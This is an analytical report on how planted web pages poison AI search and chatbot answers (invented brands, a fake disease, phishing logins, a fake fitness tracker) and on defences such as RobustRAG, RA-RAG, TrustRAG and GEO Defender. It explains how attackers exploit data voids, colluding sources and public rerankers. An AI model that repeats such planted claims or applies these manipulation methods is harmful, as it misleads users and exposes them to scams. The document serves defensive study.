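It is less clear why Claude didn't repeat the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says Claude may have been more discerning or just slower to find the page. The same ambiguity affects *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by Ahrefs, a company that sells search optimisation tools. In its test, eight AI systems answered 56 questions about Xarumei, an invented brand with its own website. ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 correctly, depending on the version, while Perplexity failed about 40% and confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Claude received a perfect score for scepticism, but Search Engine Journal objects that it had refused or been unable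 to visit the site, which would make it look as resistant as a product that read the false claims and rejected them.

Germain succeeded with a single page where 40 WordPress posts failed, most likely because his page had less competition. The WordPress posts were about a real place that other pages also described, whereas Germain's question was a nearly perfect data void, and Gizmodo found no measurable search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists. His site may also have had a better standing with search engines than a new site would.

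Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran an earlier test on a more serious subject. She invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. *Nature* and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* report that her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched.

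At least one of the preprints stated that the whole paper was made up, and the preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to value academic sources. The chatbots seem to have picked up the academic format and missed the disclaimers, though they may have seen only part of each paper.

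Three researchers in India also took the preprints as genuine and cited them in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org. Before the retraction, a model searching for corroboration could have found it in a more reputable source than the original posts. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

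### Phishing pages in answers about banks and shops

Criminals also get false pages into AI answers, and these could do much more harm. In June 2026, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in about 50 of the 2,905 responses (1.7%). Perplexity returned the most. In one case, Copilot's first link led to a fake login page for the American bank Wells Fargo.

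Every large bank has an official website, so the fake pages were competing with a well-established correct answer, but they still reached users in rare cases. However, the answers averaged about seven links, so a malicious link could appear alongside the genuine one. It is also uncertain how the pages got into the answers. Netcraft, which sells protection against such scams, treats the results as evidence of malicious GEO, but it did not test whether the criminals wrote the pages for AI systems or just for ordinary search.

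The risk is greater when the official site disappears. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and another company absorbed it. Scammers then set up copies of its shop. Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* describes ChatGPT recommending the fake sites to someone who asked for the brand's popular bags.

### Claims that face competition

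In most of these tests, the products had little or nothing to read on the subject except the planted pages. The tests show that new content can enter the answers quickly and cheaply, but not that it can displace good evidence on a disputed question. The few results on that question are mixed.

The Fudan articles about junior programmers competed with a large existing discussion, and only Qwen, Wenxin and Perplexity cited them in the first week. Counting from each product's first citation, 16 of 85 responses cited one of the articles and 3 contained a marker. The corresponding counts for the invented protocol were 129 and 66 of 205 responses. Perplexity was the only English-language product to cite the programmer articles, in 4 of 35 responses, and it never repeated a marker. No English-language product cited the articles about the invented keyboard, which competed with real keyboards.

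This fits the idea that existing coverage protects an answer, but the topics differed in other ways too, and Liu and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any single cause. They also didn't measure whether the articles changed how a product presented the debate overall.

The bixonimania test showed a similar pattern. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested familiar explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

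Deana Burke, a marketing expert, tested the same thing with a product. *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* describes how, in July 2026, she spent $11.25 and about an hour on a three-page website for an invented deodorant. Three weeks later, ChatGPT was recommending it, sometimes above brands with clinical trials. But according to Dataiads, a marketing company, ChatGPT recommended it on only two narrow queries, and an established brand still dominated the answers to thirteen broad ones. Claude and Gemini never named the invented deodorant.

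A Chinese television investigation provides the best evidence on the other side. For a consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026, an industry insider invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) says that the tracker's specifications were impossible and that he used special software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. According to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, two chatbots placed it among their top choices when asked to recommend smart health bracelets. The question did not name the Apollo-9, and plenty of real bracelets were available. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) says that one chatbot recommended it within hours and several did after three days.

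The broadcast did not name the two chatbots, and it was a demonstration rather than an experiment with repeated runs. The fake tracker also only had to be added to a list of recommended products, whereas a false answer to a factual question has to replace the correct one.

Ahrefs' second test came closer to making sources directly contradict each other. The company planted false stories about Xarumei on other sites, while the brand's official website explicitly denied them. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that almost every product used the false stories anyway. Ahrefs concluded that the most detailed story wins. Critics replied that the invented brand had no history or outside recognition, so its "official" site deserved no more trust than the others. Their objection is sound. The test shows that a denial on an unknown website carries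 little weight, but one from a known company might carry more.

In one small case after Germain's article, the *Business Insider* journalist Katie Notopoulos published a page declaring herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain. He suggests in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his claim had gained support from other pages by then, including his own BBC article exposing the hoax. If so, a page can support a claim by repeating it, even while calling it false.

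In the other case, a new page temporarily displaced an established claim. AI products had been repeating a claim that Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, had high turnover among its account managers. The agency traced this to a single 2018 review that several directories had copied. According to Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment*, Perplexity cited the agency's page on the same day it published its own staff retention figure, and soon stopped repeating the old claim. The effect faded after Perplexity changed its sources, and the citations were gone by February. The old claim was easier to displace than one backed by several independent sources because all the copies came from one review.

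None of these tests took a factual question with a well-documented answer, planted a false answer on platforms that the products often cite, and compared the responses before and after. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to do this with subjects such as medicine or elections, both of which the Fudan team excluded. But a harmless fact, such as the year a museum opened, would work just as well.

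### Company responses in 2026

Google made the clearest policy change on 15 May 2026, when it revised its spam rules to state that they also cover AI-generated answers in its search engine. The rules now list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as an example of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the revision clarified existing rules and added no new ones. Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) links the revision to the BBC's reporting.

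Instead of inventing a product, companies more commonly publish a list of the "best" products in their field and put themselves first. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list in roughly 44% of cases. In April, a Google spokesperson said the company knew about these lists and had strong protections against common forms of manipulation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026).

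Some evidence suggests that Google is acting against self-promotional lists. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles* reports research by Lily Ray, the search specialist whose tip led to Germain's test. She found that several software companies that relied heavily on such lists lost 30% to 50% of their visibility, with the sharp falls in January. Google has not confirmed that the lists were the reason, and a broad update to its ranking system in December could have affected those companies in other ways.

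Google and OpenAI both told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo checked the hot dog claim, Google's AI Overview no longer named any journalist, and ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have corrected these answers, but news articles had explained the hoax by then, so the products had accurate pages to find. The change is therefore weak evidence that either company would handle the next invented ranking better.

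Some of the fake shops disappeared from ChatGPT's shopping results after someone alerted OpenAI, according to TalkAndroid's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*. This kind of removal helps only after someone has noticed the fraud.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies behind all ten products they had tested. The companies behind six of them (ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi) acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future work. None announced a specific change in reply.

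Google's rules are most likely to deter a company that promotes itself on its own website, because the site could lose search traffic. They are less likely to deter a vendor that posts from accounts on YouTube or Sohu. Google can demote the posts, but it can hardly exclude the whole platform, and the vendor can keep posting from another account.

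## Defences that leave the model unchanged

Retraining a model is expensive, and a company that builds its search product on another firm's model usually can't do it. The company can still control which pages the model receives and what happens to its answers, and researchers have added credibility checks at both points.

### Ratings of publishers

A search system can look up each page's publisher and pass on what it finds. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested at which step this information helps. Their dataset, CONFACT, contains claims that fact-checkers had already ruled on and for which Google returned pages on both sides. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency gave conflicting reports on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron.

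The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that several audits of AI search products also used. The researchers tried removing low-rated publishers before selecting passages, adding a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, and placing a written description of the publisher next to each passage. The table covers 287 claims on which human reviewers also saw a conflict. The score in the table gives true and false claims equal weight, so a model that called every claim false would get about 45.

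| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove low-rated publishers | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe the publisher to the model | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Only the written descriptions helped all three models, and by less than three points. The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain for Llama on a larger set of 611 claims, but its results on that set show a gain of at most about 3 points when the instructions are otherwise the same. Ranking by credibility made results worse, probably because a reputable page may contain little about the claim. A single number also leaves out most of the information in a written description.

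Many publishers have no rating, so Ge and colleagues also had a language model research them and write the missing descriptions. When they turned such descriptions into ratings of high, medium or low, 70% matched an existing set of labels. Adding the automatic descriptions brought no clear improvement. One of these descriptions presented the website Tax Research UK as highly reliable, and the model relied on the site to give a wrong answer about the British deficit, despite correct data from the fact-checkers at Full Fact. The instructions allowed a rating of "low" when almost no information about a publisher existed, which would penalise new and small publishers for being unknown.

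Human ratings have their own errors, and people dispute them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits any bias in Media Bias/Fact Check, and that it gives a publisher the same rating on every topic. A user who disagrees with the rater would struggle to notice the rater's influence on the answer.

Credibility scores can also act inside the model while it runs. A language model contains attention heads, components that determine how much the processing of each word draws on earlier words. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, reduce the attention that some of these heads give to low-scored documents. They multiply the attention to each document by

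(its score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

and rescale the results to add up to one. Documents with scores of 2, 8 and 10 get multipliers of 0, 0.75 and 1. The lowest-scored document always gets zero, even if its score is 8 and the others have 9 and 10. To choose the heads, the researchers took 100 questions with a planted false document and measured how much less likely the false answer became when each head ignored that document. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, but it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model through an interface don't have.

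Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly when given four Wikipedia passages per question. Adding one false passage lowered this to 36.8%. CrAM raised it to 64.4% when the researchers supplied perfectly accurate credibility scores, but with those scores, deleting the false passage would have given 64.3%. The more informative test used scores that GPT-3.5 assigned after reading the passages. Llama then answered 62.2% correctly with CrAM and 57.7% when the system deleted low-scored passages. With GPT-3.5's scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points across three models and two sets of questions.

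Part of CrAM's success may come from how the false passages were written. Some named the correct answer while denying it, for example by stating that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in physics. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is why CrAM sometimes did better with the false passage than the unprotected model did without it.

### Reliability estimated from agreement

A system without ratings can try to infer which sources are reliable from how often they agree. If sources err independently and a question has two possible answers, a source that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the best vote gives each source the weight

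log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and picks the answer with the larger total. Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and says yes, while B and C are each right 70% of the time and say no. A's weight is log 9, or 2.20. B and C each have log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for a total of 1.69. The answer is therefore yes, with a probability of about 62%, although a simple majority would say no. A source that is right half the time has no weight, and one that is usually wrong has negative weight.

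Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because two independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. With ten possible answers and all mistakes equally likely, the odds would be more than 5 to 1 that B and C are right rather than A.

The reliabilities are usually unknown, however. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them with a method called RA-RAG:

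1. The model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. A checker replaces any answer that the source's documents don't support with "I don't know".
2. The sources vote on each question, at first with equal weights.
3. Each source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that matched the winning answer.
4. With *N* sources, each source's new weight is *Nw* − 1, a simpler rule than the logarithm. The vote then repeats until the weights settle.

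The system consults sources in order of estimated reliability and stops once four have answered the user's question. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of calls to the model from 1,000 to about 9 per question and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But the system may never consult a new publisher with a low reliability estimate if enough established ones cover the topic.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated sources, each covering 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversaries 10%. The table gives the percentage of real Google queries that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

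| Adversaries among the nine sources | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities, even when most sources were adversaries. This was possible because each adversary independently picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so adversaries seldom agreed with one another, while honest sources often did.

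The same procedure gives adversaries high weights if they agree on their false answers. Suppose four of the nine sources give the same false answer to every test question. The other five are honest, but because of their limited coverage and occasional errors, an average of only 2.7 of them answer correctly. The four colluders outvote them on about 76% of the questions in the first round, so the colluders get high weights and the honest sources get low ones. In the second round the colluders win every question, and the procedure ends up estimating their reliability at 100% and the honest sources' at zero. Four adversaries lowered RA-RAG's score by only a few points in the published test, but four that colluded this way would control its answers.

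A patient attacker would not need accomplices for the test questions, because a source could answer those truthfully, earn a high weight and lie only about the product the attacker wants to promote. Hwang and colleagues recognise a similar risk, that a reliable account might suddenly spread false information after someone hacks it.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims by two politicians and a social media account, checking each claim against Google News. They estimated one politician's reliability at 17.5%, close to the 16.5% calculated from fact-checkers' verdicts. Their estimates for the other two were about 7 to 8 percentage points too low. These claims had plenty of news coverage, but the researchers warn that specialised topics offer fewer sources to compare.

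### A guarantee for a limited number of false passages

A system doesn't need to estimate reliability if no single passage can have much influence on its answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A passage containing false claims or hidden instructions can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it can't affect how the model reads the others.

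For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose a search returns ten passages and an attacker inserts one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage. If five of the nine remaining honest passages support answer A, three support B and one supports neither, A leads by two votes. The attacker controls only one vote, so the inserted passage can't change the winner, whatever it contains. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of inserted passages.

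Free-form answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each word at most once per answer. It then keeps the words that occur often enough and asks the model to answer from those words alone. An attacker who controls one passage can raise any word's count by only one, which limits the number of possible word lists, so researchers can generate the model's answer to each. A second version combines the model's next-word probabilities in a similar way.

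Formally, the guarantee for a question is

quality(*r*) ≥ τ for every answer *r* that an attacker can cause

where the attacker may insert up to *k′* passages with any content, at any rank, and knows the whole system. When quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that no such attack can make the answer wrong.

With the defence, Mistral 7B answered 81% of multiple-choice news questions correctly from ten passages when there was no attack, and was guaranteed to answer at least 71% correctly if one passage was corrupted. For short free-form answers, the figures were 71% and 38%. Under two actual attacks on the short-answer task, it answered 72% correctly each time with the defence, but only 5% and 16% without it. Answering from each passage separately took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

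Researchers can compute the guarantee for a benchmark because they know the honest passages and the correct answers. Operators of a live product know neither, so they can't tell a user whether a particular answer is protected.

RobustRAG's protection fails when the attacker controls more passages than the guarantee allows. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted. Hwang and colleagues found the same weakness with their simulated sources: accuracy dropped from 67.6% with one adversary to 45.7% with four and 20.1% with seven. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to capture many top search results. This assumption is reasonable for popular questions but not for data voids, where an attacker can easily supply most of the pages. RobustRAG also counts eight copies of one story as eight votes unless something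 like the provenance gate merges them first.

Reading passages separately works poorly when no single page contains the answer. On the *DRNoise* tasks, a system that read each document alone would get a clear answer only from the planted document. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts.

The keyword count can also discard correct information from honest publishers. With the standard settings, once more than five passages yield an answer, the system drops any word that appears in only one of those answers, whether that answer is correct or false.

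### Clusters of similar pages

An attacker who plants several pages often generates them with the same prompt, so they resemble one another. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to find them. It converts each retrieved page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the pages into two groups, and removes a group whose members are suspiciously similar. It also compares the wording within a group, to avoid removing honest pages grouped with a single false one.

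Clustering can't detect a single false page, so TrustRAG adds a second step. The model writes down what it remembers about the question, compares this with the remaining pages, discards what conflicts or seems irrelevant, and decides whether to rely on its memory or on the pages. On one set of questions, with one false page planted for each, Mistral Nemo answered 28% correctly without a defence, 38% with clustering alone and 74% with both steps. It answered 57% correctly from memory alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second step, which depends partly on the model already knowing the answer.

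People often search for information that a model can't supply from its training, such as recent events. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional news, with no attack. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.1% to 5.8%.

Clustering also flags honest repetition as deception. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses a similar filter because planted documents tend to share phrasing or templates, but so do newspaper reprints of a wire story and shop listings that copy a manufacturer's specifications. Removing all the copies, including the original, discards real evidence, while merging them into one would keep it. Like the provenance gate, such a filter may miss copies that vary in structure as well as wording.

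### Detectors of pages written for AI

Defences against false claims and hidden instructions may miss a page that is accurate but rewritten to attract citations. In September 2026, Li and colleagues presented GEO Defender, which targets such pages. Its first part is a small reranker trained on examples to rank an original page, and another relevant page, above a rewritten version of the original. The training also keeps the honest pages close to their original order. The second part is a list of written advice for the model, such as which patterns should reduce its trust in a page and which features protect an honest one. Another language model drafts and revises this advice by comparing successful and failed answers.

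Building both parts took only 36 examples. The test had 616 cases, each with one rewritten page among ten, and included four rewriting methods absent from the examples. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cited the rewritten page in 50.3% of answers without the defence and 6.2% with it. A simple warning about manipulation lowered the rate only to 47.0%. With GPT-5.5, either part of GEO Defender alone lowered the rate to about 10%, but the written advice alone also made the model cite fewer honest pages.

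Li and colleagues count every rewritten page as an attack, even though the rewriting preserves the facts. They don't compare the 6.2% citation rate with the rate for the same pages before the rewrite, which a fair correction would restore. The models read the top five of ten pages, so an average page would reach them about half the time, and 6.2% looks more like a penalty than a correction. A small shop that used an AI writing tool to make an accurate page clearer could lose nearly all of its citations.

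The paper's main measure of harm to honest pages is the total number of citations they receive, which stayed at 94% of what it was when no page had been rewritten. But the total doesn't show which honest pages lost citations. It would be unchanged if one plainly written page lost all its citations and a famous brand's page gained as many.

Li and colleagues also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Such filters can catch gibberish, but this one was more likely to flag an honest page than a manipulated one. It flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of the 5,544 honest ones (4.5%).

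Even a much better detector could do a lot of damage at that false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulated pages but also flags 4.5% of honest ones. If 5% of 1,000 pages were manipulated, it would flag 45 manipulated pages and 43 honest ones. If only 1% were manipulated, it would flag 9 manipulated pages and 45 honest ones. A large brand that loses one page still has retailers and reviewers writing about it, but a small business may depend on a single page and never learn why that page disappeared.

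Li and colleagues describe GRADA, an earlier defence, as reranking pages by how they relate to each other. They group it with RobustRAG and TrustRAG as a method designed for pages that contain falsehoods, instructions or an attacker's chosen answer. If such a reranker ranks pages higher for resembling the rest, it will favour coordinated copies over a small publisher's page that reports something new.

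### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers learn how it works. Xiang and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness in AI security, which is why they sought a proof.

| Defence | What an informed attacker could do | Attackers considered in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher ratings (CONFACT) | Buy a well-rated site or post on a well-rated platform | None; the conflicts came from ordinary searches |
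| CrAM | Write false pages that score well | False news-style passages by GPT-3.5, not adapted to the scorer |
| RA-RAG | Collude, or stay truthful until it matters | Sources that choose their errors independently |
| RobustRAG | Place more passages than the guarantee allows | Any attacker within the limit, with full knowledge |
| TrustRAG | Vary the planted pages and choose facts the model doesn't know | Four previously published attacks |
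| GEO Defender | Rewrite a page until the reranker accepts it | Seven existing rewriting methods, not adapted to the defence |

RobustRAG has the strongest evidence because its proof covers attacks not yet invented. Zhou and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows the retriever and the model, but the four attacks they describe were not designed to get past TrustRAG. GEO Defender may be the easiest to practise against, because its code is public and its reranker builds on a model anyone can download. An attacker could use a private copy to test and revise a page, much as CORE uses a model's rankings to revise text.

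Publisher ratings are the defence least tested against attackers, but they may be the hardest to defeat, because an attacker would need to take over or imitate a publisher with a good rating. That advantage disappears on open platforms, where the domain's rating applies to anyone who opens an account.

Some of these defences could work together. Xiang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of corrupted passages before RobustRAG's vote, and publisher ratings or merging copies might do this. However, the vote is reliable only while useful honest passages outnumber false ones, so a filter that wrongly removes honest pages can make the final answer easier to attack.

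## Training models to judge sources better

A filter can block a page, but the model still chooses what to search for, when to stop searching and which of the remaining pages to rely on. Developers can change how it makes these choices with further training if they can define good judgement precisely enough to reward it.

### OpenAI's stated aims

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. In the first version, OpenAI told models to treat quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as untrusted data, and to handle any instructions inside them as "information rather than instructions". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, called this rule very good. The rule protects models against prompt injection but doesn't help them decide what to believe.

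The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and that the Spec is now organised around five values. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

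In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two latest versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. One difficult case is when two plausible pages contradict each other.

### Answers that ignore repetition

Researchers have tried to train models, mostly small ones, to judge sources better. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. According to Schuster and colleagues, it taught models to consider information about a source's credibility when writing an answer. A model trained this way still needs someone to supply that information correctly.

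Schuster and colleagues set a narrower goal. In their tests, a second copy of a social media table had outweighed a government source, and they wanted a model to answer as if the second copy were not there. They took two copies of Gemma 3 4B, kept one fixed as the teacher, and trained the other, the student, to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

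Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second trains the student to answer a prompt that contains a repeated table as the teacher answered it without the repetition. Suppose the teacher gives the registry's answer a probability of 60% when each table appears once, but the student gives it 35% when the rival table appears twice. The second term pushes the student's 35% towards 60%.

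The training used 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private persons as the sources. The test used 361 other entities, with government offices and social media accounts as the sources. When a government table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, training reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government table fell less, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

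These results come from combining the training with a prompt to consider source credibility, so they don't show the effect of the training alone. The training also used exact copies, which software could simply delete in this setting. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that real systems can't remove duplicates so easily and shouldn't do so without considering their sources. They don't know whether the method works in more realistic conditions. Testing it on paraphrases is an obvious next step.

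The method makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If the teacher favours a source for a bad reason, the student learns to favour it too, regardless of repetition. Schuster and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe a better ranking, because they believe no ranking of sources is right in every context. They generally favour trust in institutions, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

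### Reliability labels and verdicts

Many fact-checking systems label each source's reliability and let the model decide how to use the label. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) examines what models do with these labels. Its test, TrustSwap, gives a model a claim and several passages, each with its web domain and a label of high, medium, low or unknown trust. The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a hand-made list of about 150 domains, and rules based on the ending of the web address.

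The model returns a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a decision on whether to search further. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, leave every text and domain unchanged, and run the model again. They count how often the verdict changes among cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two versions.

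One claim was that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had removed thousands of gang members. Two passages from the agency's website gave the number as 5,396 and 5,872. When the passages were labeled high-trust, a Qwen3 4B model that the researchers had trained for fact-checking rated the claim as supported with 95% confidence. When they were labeled low-trust, the model's confidence fell to between 30% and 50%, it requested more evidence, and it changed its verdict to "insufficient".

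Across 1,584 claims from three datasets and two versions of the prompt, the swap alone changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models and between 16% and 50% in Veri-R1, an existing model trained to verify claims. However, Su and colleagues did not use the prompt format Veri-R1 was trained with. The models' confidence and their requests for further search each moved in the sensible direction in 49 of 50 comparisons.

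Su and colleagues next trained the Qwen3 models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended on the verdict, the format and the choice of evidence, but not on the labels. In a variant called trust-swap augmentation, each training claim appeared both with the original labels and with swapped ones, and the correct verdict stayed the same. The table shows the share of confident verdicts that changed in the main test, which used the largest dataset and a prompt that explained the labels but gave no advice.

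| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 15.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with swapped labels | 7.8% | 14.7% |

Ordinary training made the 8B model more dependent on labels in all six combinations of dataset and prompt. Its effect on the 4B model was small and inconsistent. The increase at 8B came entirely from switches to or from "insufficient", which rose from 6.3% to 12.5% of confident cases. Reversals between "supports" and "refutes" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

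A flaw in the training data probably doesn't explain the increase. The evidence refuted every training claim that had a low-trust source, so the model could have learned to answer "refutes" whenever it saw a low-trust label. A model that had learned this shortcut should switch from "supports" to "refutes" when trust labels fall, but those switches became less common.

Training on swapped labels helped the 4B model in four of the six combinations, reducing label-driven changes by 7% to 35% in relative terms without reducing accuracy. The benefit carried over to removing all labels, a change the model had not seen in training. The 8B model improved by 0.36 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance. Su and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the 8B model may have learned too little from the extra examples because they had to train it at a quarter of the learning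 rate for the same 25 steps.

The method did not reduce reversals at either size. A prompt stating that labels should not affect the verdict increased label-driven changes in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the prompt also included an instruction to ask for more search instead of committing when only low-trust evidence was available, which encouraged some of the extra abstentions.

### Whether credibility should change the verdict

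Calling these changes errors assumes a rule that not all researchers accept. Su and colleagues hold that the content of the evidence should decide the verdict, while labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it searches further. They argue that a label can be wrong, outdated or manipulated, and that a model loses no information by expressing its doubts through its confidence and its decision to search. By contrast, Pan and colleagues gave models credibility information so that it would influence the answer, as did the studies that introduced CrAM and the CONFACT dataset.

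When sources conflict, judging them by content alone loses information. Suppose two equally plausible pages give different opening years for a museum, and one of the two must be right. One page comes from a source that is right 90% of the time and the other from a source that is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the better source are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4), or 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the reliabilities were swapped, the other year would be the better answer. The content gives no reason to choose either year, and lowering the model's confidence doesn't help the user tell which is more likely.

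Su and colleagues' argument is stronger when all the sources agree. If every source loses its high rating at once, no rival claim has gained support, so a switch from "supports" to "refutes" makes little sense. They found that 74% of the trained 4B model's reversals occurred where the evidence included high-trust sources and no low-trust ones. They conclude that weighting sources by reliability could not explain these reversals.

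That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the evidence could also include sources labeled medium or unknown, and the swap didn't change those labels. If a medium-trust source disagreed with a high-trust one, the swap would make the medium-trust source the more trusted of the two. A model might also take a "low" label to mean that a source is usually wrong, and so treat its support for a claim as evidence against it.

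One of the paper's examples is ambiguous in a similar way. The claim was that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the US congressman John Lewis. A Facebook page reported that the church's pastor had referred to social distancing. When the swap raised that page's label from low to high, the model switched from "supports" to "refutes", the correct verdict, with 95% confidence both times. The label was artificial, but a reader who believed it would have had a reason to give the page more weight.

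Abstention raises a different problem for the strict rule. If a system answers only when it is more than 50% confident, a label that properly lowers its confidence from 95% to 40% should also make it abstain. Something close to this happened with the claim about ICE. Su and colleagues accept that a weaker rule, which counts only reversals as errors, is defensible. They recommend the weaker rule for systems that pass abstentions to human fact-checkers, and the strict rule for systems that publish verdicts directly or whose labels someone could manipulate.

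Even under the strict rule, an attacker who marks accurate pages as unreliable can lower the system's confidence and make it waste searches. A rating can reasonably help settle a conflict if the search system looks up the publisher from the page's actual address, but a label that the attacker can write should not affect any of the three outputs.

### Echoes and the reward for guessing

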